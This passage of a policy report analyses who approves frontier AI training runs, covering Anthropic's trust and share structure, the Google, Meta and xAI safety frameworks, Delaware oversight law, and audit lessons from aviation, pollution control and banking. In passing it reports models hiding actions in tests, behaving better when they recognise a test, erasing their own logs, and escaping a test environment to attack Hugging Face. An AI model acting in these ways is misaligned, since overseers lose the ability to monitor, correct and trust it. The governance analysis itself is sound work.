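| Appoint or remove the seventh director | The trust, if the nominating committee consents |
| Elect the other three directors | Shareholders, with any four founders controlling 50.1% of the votes |
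| Dissolve the trust | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |

The trust can choose directors who might approve or veto a training run or dismiss Dario Amodei, but it cannot do these things itself. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

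### What a falling share price would cost

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in the listing and another $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR. Investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion. Each of the seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per employee, or about $17 million if the estimate includes the founders' stakes. Early employees probably hold far more than the average and recent ones far less. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

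If the shares fell by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so about $400 million of each founder's loss would come from money they intend to keep. The rest would come from money meant for charity, which the founders may care about just as much.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying for most of its contracted cloud computing if it paused a training run. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, put these agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and reported that the company cannot cancel most of them. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Directors who refused to let AI models help build a successor would be rejecting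 the plan on which investors had just bought shares.

### How the trust could end

Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. NPR reported after the listing that dissolving it requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. If both accounts are right, outside investors can no longer remove the trust without the founders. This protects the trust from impatient investors, but it gives the most important say to the co-founders, who are executives and senior staff the trust is supposed to check.

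Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, thinks the arrangement could fail in a dispute over safety. He gave NPR the example of a disagreement about whether to release a very advanced model or hold it back for a few months of extra tests. The founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights", he said. Unlike the trustees, they would have shares to protect. The argument applies equally well to a dispute over training. Events at OpenAI in 2023 give it some support, since employees' threat to leave helped defeat a board that was within its legal rights.

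Some features of Anthropic's rules weaken the argument. A single founder can save the trust by refusing consent. Also, according to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. If Class E counts in a vote on the trust, as his reading implies, the employees with the most votes would be those who had pledged the most. They might worry less about the share price than their colleagues, although their charities would want it to stay high.

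However, seven founders who have worked together for years may not judge independently. The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* warns of groupthink among them. Former employees told the columnist that it was hard to contradict the prevailing view of existential risk inside the company. But that view holds that AI could be catastrophic, so founders who all shared it might side with the trustees against one of their own.

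On 7 October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. Loops found no way in the charter for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. An earlier analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had reached a similar conclusion. At that time, changing the trust through the charter required the votes of at least 75% of the directors, but the charter did not prevent changes under the trust agreement.

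Loops also raised the possibility that the voting agreement obliges the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, and urged Anthropic to publish both documents at once instead of waiting for the listing. The reported terms for dissolving the trust leave open whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority vote. If it does, the founders can carry the vote alone; otherwise, they need the support of employees or outside investors.

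### A disputed training run

Suppose Anthropic is ready to start reinforcement learning on its next model. The safety staff object because the current model concealed some of its actions in tests and they cannot explain why. Amodei thinks the monitoring is good enough. A rival has just released a stronger model, and analysts expect Anthropic's shares to fall if its next model is late.

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and under the scaling policy the board and the trust hear about it afterwards. The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain events. Loops' account of the charter gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. A training run on Anthropic's own systems involves neither. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, so Amodei might well consult them. If he did not,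 they would depend on a director or an employee to tell them in advance.

Suppose an employee raises a concern with Narasimhan or Liddell, the members of the safety and risk committee, and they bring it to the full board. If the three directors elected by shareholders vote to proceed and the three elected by the trust vote to wait, a seventh director would decide the outcome. But Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Under the charter in force then, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Owning shares would probably not have counted as one, because every shareholder benefits from a higher share price. With the seat empty, Amodei could have settled a vote on his own decision. He would lose that power if the seat was filled or if Anthropic dropped the rule when it listed.

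If Amodei persuades one of the trust's directors to vote to proceed, the trust can remove her. Nobody else votes the Class T share, so this might take only as long as the trustees need to agree, though four trustees could split evenly. Finding a replacement may take much longer. The trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. Trustees would presumably move faster in a crisis, especially if they already had a candidate in mind, but a new director would still need time to understand the evidence. A training run can be over in weeks. Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait would leave very little time for any of this, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the industry might be enough.

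Even if the trust replaced all three of its directors, it would still need the seventh director's vote. If that director supported Amodei, the trust could not remove them unless the nominating committee agreed.

The public would see only part of the dispute. US securities rules require a listed company to announce a director's departure within days, so a removal would quickly become public. The staff's objection, the trustees' advice and a divided vote could all remain private. Anthropic's next Risk Report might describe the disagreement, but that report could appear months later. Gadinis expects the listing to bring out more information because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. He is probably right about matters that affect revenue, but investors can't as easily ask about an unannounced training run, since they may not know it exists.

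### Whether the trust has to fight

A trustee with no equity can tell a chief executive that a training run should wait without risking her own money. Of the people with formal power over Anthropic, the trustees come closest to the independence that Thompson's account of conflicts of interest requires. However, as far as the published accounts show, the directors they elect are not barred from holding equity, and listed companies commonly pay directors partly in shares.

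Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* argues that guardians like the trustees may do too little, because they gain nothing by fighting founders and investors, or too much, because they lose nothing by making mistakes. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would end its licence in Israel because they thought selling there was inconsistent with that mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. A year later it gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision had the opposite of its intended effect.

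Fried and Reiter see the power to dissolve Anthropic's trust as a sensible protection for investors against this kind of failure. But the comparison with Ben & Jerry's is weaker for a training run than for a sales licence, because the Ben & Jerry's directors needed a lasting victory, while trustees who want three more months of tests need only delay the run for that long. If the founders dissolved the trust afterwards, the tests would still have taken place, but the trust would be gone after delaying one model.

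Trustees may also influence decisions through private conversations. Gadinis told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders helped them delay the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for several months. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 and released a similar model with additional safeguards in June. This is the best evidence that the trust has influenced a decision, though Gadinis added that the founders believed they were ahead of their competitors. The founders may also have wanted the delay themselves, so it is hard to tell whether the trustees persuaded anyone.

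An unused power can still influence people who expect its holder to use it. Amodei knows that the trust could publicly remove three directors, and the listing has made this threat more serious. A public dispute would probably hurt the share price, and each founder has billions at stake. But as Tallarita points out, a fall in the price would also give employees a reason to side with the founders.

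Anthropic has played down the possibility of such a confrontation. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. This would have reassured investors, but if he was right, a chief executive has less reason to worry about what the trustees might do.

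The trust could make its threat more credible without new legal powers. It could fill its vacant seats and keep a list of people ready to serve as directors. Its directors could propose a rule that the company must notify the board before training a successor and may not begin until the board has voted. They would need four votes to pass it, so they would have to persuade the seventh director or one of the three whom the founders can elect.

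## Approval at Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Google belongs to Alphabet, and both Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX disclosed details of the AI business when it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026 (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*).

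The founders control the votes at these companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Alphabet in the same way, and Musk controls SpaceX. Anthropic's founders have half the votes too, but its trust elects some of the directors. Zuckerberg, who is also Meta's chief executive, can replace any director, so he could vote out a board that refused a training run he wanted. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, and Page and Brin could overrule him or back him against a reluctant board.

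### Who decides under each framework

The table compares three safety frameworks: the 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the 7 April version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| Question | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves continued training? | Not stated; above a threshold, only security must be adequate | Not stated; two executives set the risk level that the decision depends on | Not stated; the risks must be acceptable |
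| Who approves internal use? | An unnamed "governance function", for high-risk uses of models above a threshold | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, where the deployment rules cover internal use | Not stated; the risks must be acceptable |
| What about models that automate AI research? | Two thresholds | One threat scenario, with tests | Not stated |
| What does the board do? | Not stated | Oversees compliance in general | Not stated |
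| What do outsiders do? | Advise when Google asks; authorities may get notice | Advise when Meta asks; authorities may get notice | Advise when xAI asks; authorities get notice of incidents where the law requires it |

Google has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates. It reaches the higher one when it could replace "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at about the same cost. Google decides whether "any" means a single team or every team, and a model could cross the threshold much earlier if it means a single team.

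Above either threshold, the governance function must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work. Google's example of such work is automating AI research, so of the three companies, it comes closest to requiring approval for AI-driven successor training. But Google explicitly exempts further development of the model from this approval. Training can continue if Google considers the model's security adequate, and it may decide this because the security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

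The timing of Google's tests weakens the rule on internal use. Google requires its full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but its researchers may start using the model well before then. Google would also learn that a model had crossed the lower research threshold only after researchers had used the model for the work that needed approval. Google partly compensates with early-warning levels and a separate, lower threshold for models that might evade oversight. Models above that threshold need the same approval for high-risk internal use.

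Google describes its governance in one paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but names no officer or board committee. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and criticised Google's reliance on internal judgment. Cases may well reach Pichai or the directors, but outsiders cannot assess conflicts of interest without knowing who the approver is.

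Meta identifies two people who can approve deployment, the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under him. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta's push to build better models, as Weiss (2026) describes in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, so he can approve models whose development he runs. Employees can confidentially report breaches of Meta's framework, but their reports ultimately go to Wang and the director as well as to an internal compliance team.

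Until April 2026, Meta's rule for a model at its critical threshold was "Stop". It is now "Develop with Mitigations", which lets training continue if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. A model now has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one. Meta can reasonably defend letting training continue, because engineers can sometimes fix a danger, and staff may hesitate to report a crossed threshold if the only response is to stop. But the decision to halt training now depends on a judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough.

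Meta treats automated research as a risk of losing control, because new abilities could appear faster than the company can test for them. It looks at whether a model can do the research work of one of its senior engineers, or whether AI progress has substantially accelerated. One sign of acceleration would be models reaching top scores on at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, within six months of each benchmark's publication. That evidence would take months to gather and depends on how difficult other people make their benchmarks. In April 2026, Meta reported in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* that its Muse Spark model lacked the autonomy to pose this risk.

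xAI has the broadest rule on paper. It will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but it does not specify who determines this. xAI (2025) had promised quantitative thresholds in its previous framework, dated 31 December. The June version refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures. In it, xAI also calls the idea of a superintelligent system escaping its developers "speculation". Two weeks later, OpenAI's much less capable agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

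The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also rates xAI poorly. xAI received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI's model is currently weaker than Google's. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* gives Grok 4.7 a score of 34 on a composite of nine benchmarks, against 59 for Google's best model. The weakness of xAI's procedure will matter more if the company catches up.

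### Delays in 2026

Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, missed the date and eventually shelved the model. Blaze Media's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026) presents the missed launch as a sign that Google was falling behind its competitors. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Google was showing restraint, since a company may drop a model because it isn't good enough.

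On 30 September, Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, saying it wanted to keep hackers from misusing the model. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google planned to let in more users once it was convinced the model was robust enough, according to Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google made that judgment itself, and Kavukcuoglu announced general access in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) 13 days after the restricted launch.

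Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on the work of independent testers. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* and noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Argon was also much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it was being tested. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence about how much this affected the results, and he did not think the model was dangerous enough to raise major alarms.

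The restriction did not stop Google from developing a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which it announced about two weeks after opening Argon to the public. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that "our researchers and models are working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", according to Hindustan Times. He added that Google was also strengthening its safeguards. By then, Google's teams had watched Carbon work for days on difficult engineering problems. The company again gave cybersecurity experts access before its paying subscribers.

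Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg cited the delay in September when he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The delay shows that Meta had some willingness to put safety ahead of a launch date. But it is weak support for Zuckerberg's wider conclusion, because it does not show that Meta would do the same next time or that its rivals would do it at all. The delay also concerned a launch, and Meta could keep using the model to build the next one.

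### What directors owe under Delaware law

Alphabet and Meta have long been incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed much of the American law on directors' duties. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware judge held that directors can be liable for failing to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. The state's supreme court later held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to create a reporting system, or if they create one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

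The clearest example is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. The court let shareholders' claims proceed because the board had no system of its own for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. Boeing's directors faced a similar case in 2021 after two crashes of the 737 MAX.

*The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 analysis from Stanford Law School, extends this reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which systems make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at doing so with each cycle, and operate with little human approval. If a company's main products depend on such a system, a court could treat its safety and controllability as a central risk, as food safety was for Blue Bell. Directors would then need regular reports on whether people approve the system's changes to itself,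 whether engineers keep it isolated, and whether its logs can be altered. Evidence that the system had begun erasing its own logs might be a warning sign.

The duty also applies to executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that officers must report warning signs in their own areas to the board. Stanford Law School gives the example of a chief AI officer who approved the training plan. At Meta, that officer is Wang. If he learned that a model could change its own training procedure without leaving a record, he would have to tell the directors, even though Meta's framework does not require it.

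No court has yet applied the duty to self-improving AI, and shareholders would find it hard to win such a case. They must plead specific facts showing bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty. Negligence is not enough. Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued its directors after hackers used the company's updates to break into thousands of customers' networks. The court dismissed the claims because the complaint did not show bad faith, despite the board's poor oversight of security.

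The bad-faith requirement also gives directors a reason to avoid warnings, because a director who ignored a clear warning is in more legal danger than one whose lawyers never raised the issue. Directors must have some reporting system, which limits this incentive, but a court may accept any reasonable one. Google's and Meta's published frameworks would probably help their directors, although Delaware judges have refused to accept oversight that exists only on paper.

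A board that fully meets its *Caremark* duty can still approve a dangerous training run. The duty requires directors to receive notice of central risks, but it does not set a limit on how much risk they may accept. Courts rarely second-guess a lawful business decision that informed directors made in good faith. The duty therefore gives directors better information but does not remove their interest in approving the run.

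*Caremark* also protects shareholders far more than outsiders. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. An outsider harmed by an AI model cannot sue under *Caremark*, and the harm counts only to the extent that it costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost business. Outsiders benefit more when a law forbids the dangerous conduct, because directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even when doing so would be profitable.

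Lawsuits also come late. In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers went on trial over the company's handling of users' private data, seven years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They settled on the second day. A training run lasts weeks or months, so a suit like this could punish a bad approval but would be very unlikely to stop the run.

Shareholders of xAI's parent, SpaceX, may have even less chance of suing successfully over AI oversight. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a Delaware ruling on AI oversight would not bind a court hearing claims against its directors. A 2025 Texas law also lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. Few investors other than Musk could meet that requirement at a company as valuable as SpaceX.

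### Whether a diversified company has less at stake

Google and Meta might seem better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to refuse to train a successor model, because neither depends on a single model for its survival. A delay that cost $30 billion would take 1% from the shareholders of a company worth $3 trillion, but 10% from those of a company worth $300 billion. Google released no new top model from February to late September, and its advertising business kept it going. Anthropic's business plan depends on its next models, and it has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts to pay for.

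However, the people who approve a model may depend on its success much more than the company does. The head of an AI division can lose their budget, reputation and job if the next model fails, even if the advertising business is doing well. Diversification therefore reduces the conflict more for Zuckerberg or Pichai than for Wang, whom Meta has put in charge of the decision. Google might have a similar problem, depending on who belongs to its governance function.

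Diversified companies also face pressure to race. By July, analysts were asking whether Gemini still counted as a frontier model, according to Blaze Media, and Pichai reportedly insisted that Google would be at the frontier when Gemini 4 came out. A company with large profits can keep training for years without raising money from outside investors, so fewer people are in a position to refuse to fund it.

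Stanford Law School makes a different argument about size. If ten products depend on the same self-improving system, a failure would affect all ten, so a diversified company may have more to lose than one with a single product. This fits Google reasonably well, since it offers Gemini in Search, in its own app and to outside developers. Directors who understood this risk would have a reason to be careful. But a better model would also improve all ten products, so the larger company would also have more to gain from approving it.

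## Company-run approval in aviation, pollution control and banking

Nobody has yet measured how much a frontier developer's stake in a successor model distorts its decision to approve it. Other industries have let companies judge their own safety for much longer, and in three of them investigators or economists later compared those judgements with what happened. Boeing's employees certify much of its design work, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, and large banks calculate how risky their own loans are.

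### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before American airlines can fly it. The agency has never employed enough engineers to check every part, so Congress has long allowed it to delegate some checks to people outside government, many of whom work for the manufacturers. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the companies, who dealt directly with its own specialists. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which a manufacturer chooses and manages a unit of such employees. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. The members of its unit, known as authorized representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design meet federal rules, while Boeing pays them and employs their managers.

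The engineers who designed a flight control system know its weak points better than a visiting official could, and delegating routine checks leaves the FAA's specialists more time for new and hazardous features. American airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout that period. Many other factors influenced that record, but delegation was at least compatible with very safe flying.

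Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus plane, the A320neo. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensors repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both crews lost control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

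Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that at least one authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data. Those two problems later led to the crashes. His colleagues dismissed such concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not take them to the FAA.

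Other information did not reach the regulator either. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to report the test, and it did not tell the FAA or the airlines. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail. Key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not heard of the change at the time.

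Boeing also drew less FAA scrutiny to MCAS by not classifying it as a safety-critical system. According to an internal email from June 2013, an authorized representative acting for the FAA agreed with a plan to avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training by describing MCAS as part of the plane's existing speed trim function.

Many representatives felt pressure from their employer. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The pressure could come without an order. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports the investigators' conclusion that everyone working on the programme could see the pressure to keep to the schedule.

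The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts. In a February 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% did not believe safety concerns would be addressed. An outside approver who works with one company for years may come to share its priorities, even without owning stock in it.

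Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The majority that wrote it had a political interest in a harsh verdict, though much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. The crashes also had causes other than delegation. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same plane had stopped MCAS by cutting electrical power to the tail control, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, and if they were right, complying with the rules was not enough to keep a dangerous plane out of service.

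When Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, it still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but with new restrictions. The FAA must now approve each new member of the manufacturer's unit that does this work. It may not delegate certain findings on critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. Managers who interfere with the unit's work can be fined.

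An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. A law against pressuring employees is unlikely to make them disregard who sets their pay.

Like Boeing, frontier developers rely on expert insiders, and the people who best understand a training run work for the company that wants it to go ahead. The 2016 warning is evidence that insider knowledge is valuable, because a Boeing employee identified the hazard two years before the first accident. It is also evidence that a company can have this knowledge and still approve the product. The 2020 act addressed this problem by requiring the company to pass information on, while leaving the checking to the people who know the plane.

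The comparison with aviation is weaker on standards. Aviation has detailed rules built up from a century of accidents, so investigators could compare the ten seconds a pilot took to respond in a Boeing test with the four seconds assumed in government guidance. No comparable public rule defines an acceptable result when a model in training tries to escape its test environment, and AI developers decide for themselves what counts as a bad result.

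### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Boeing is a single case, so nobody can test how the certification of the 737 MAX would have differed with independent engineers, but four economists working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat could test the effect of independence on pollution checks.

From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports, but in practice a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor.

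Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

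The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant could not choose its auditor or reward a favourable report. Technicians from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

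The other plants kept the ordinary system, and near the end of the second year the technicians made unannounced checks on a sample of them as well. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the technicians found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading looks plausible and attracts little attention, while the technicians found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the standard, but the true share was about 56%.

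Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings they reported fell just under the limit when the true figure was 14%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Most of it came from changes in who hired and paid the auditors and whether anyone repeated their work.

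Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The worst polluters made the cuts because the Pollution Control Board used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

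Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whose work nobody checks can keep the money and skip the measurements, while an auditor who depends on the plant for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no separate comparison group for it. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and technicians might eventually learn to collude.

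Gujarat adopted much of the design in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre that coordinated the work. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the reformed system also keeps the re-checks. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article in Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

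The same conflict of interest arises in AI, because frontier developers also choose their own outside evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. The remedy is harder to copy. Random assignment worked because dozens of firms could do roughly the same job at hundreds of plants. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and there are only a handful of developers to assign them to. Paying for accuracy also requires a correct answer to check the evaluation against, such as the technicians' reading of the same chimney ten days later.

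Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters properly just for the visit. A model that recognises a test may likewise behave better during it, even if the evaluator is independent.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital because that can raise the return to shareholders. Under the international rules of 1988, a loan to a company generally needed 8% capital whether the borrower was healthy or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore hold the same capital against riskier loans and charge more interest on them. The Basel II agreement of 2004 tried to match capital to risk by allowing banks to use their own models to estimate how likely each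 borrower was to default.

The formula uses the bank's estimate to calculate the loss in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand, then subtracts the average loss, which the bank must cover separately. Suppose a bank lends a large company €100 million for two and a half years, and the rules assume that it would lose 45% of the money in a default. The bank needs about €7.4 million of capital if it puts the chance of default at 1% a year, and about €9.2 million if it puts the chance at 2%. A bank that reports 1% when the true chance is 2% reduces its requirement by about a fifth.

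Germany introduced the model-based approach gradually, so economists could compare loans made under the old and new rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans and found that banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money than those made under the old one, although the banks' models rated them as less risky.

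The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, Behn and colleagues also reported that banks underestimated risk more when they had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not normally produce. This evidence weakens the innocent explanation but does not rule it out, because the new rules arrived shortly before the financial crisis, when honest forecasters also underestimated defaults.

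Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They compared banks' risk estimates for loans the banks had made jointly, so each bank was rating the same risk. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a lower capital requirement, gave lower risk estimates.

Banks' own risk models had the advantage of using what staff knew about borrowers, which a rule that treats every company alike ignores. But the gains did not go where regulators intended. Behn and colleagues found that large banks, which could afford to build the models, got lower capital charges and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they added that total credit risk in the banking system had risen, and argued for simpler, more transparent rules.

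In 2017 regulators agreed on a partial remedy, a floor that prevents a bank's total capital requirement based on its own models from falling below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Banks can still use what they know, but the floor limits how much they can gain by being optimistic.

When an AI developer such as Anthropic decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold for stricter duties, it is in the position of a bank choosing between 1% and 2%. Either can reach a convenient result without lying, through a series of small judgements that are each defensible. The German evidence also shows the limits of outside approval, since supervisors had to approve the banks' models before use.

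Banks and regulators share a definition of default and can check whether a borrower has repaid. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so an outsider who thinks a developer's figure is too low has much less evidence for challenging it than a bank regulator has.

### Finding out who was wrong

Outsiders could show that the auditors and banks were wrong because they had results to check against. The table compares the three industries with successor-model training on this point.

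| | Aircraft | Pollution audits | Bank loans | Successor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard | The government | The government | Banking regulators | Mostly the developer |
| What results outsiders can check | A few accidents, and test records if the company hands them over | A second reading within days | Thousands of loans a year | Incidents and later tests, if the developer reports them |
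| Whether an outsider can repeat the judgement | In part, with enough specialists | Yes, with the same equipment | Yes, with the loan records | The tests, with access to the model; the forecast of a future model's behaviour only in part |

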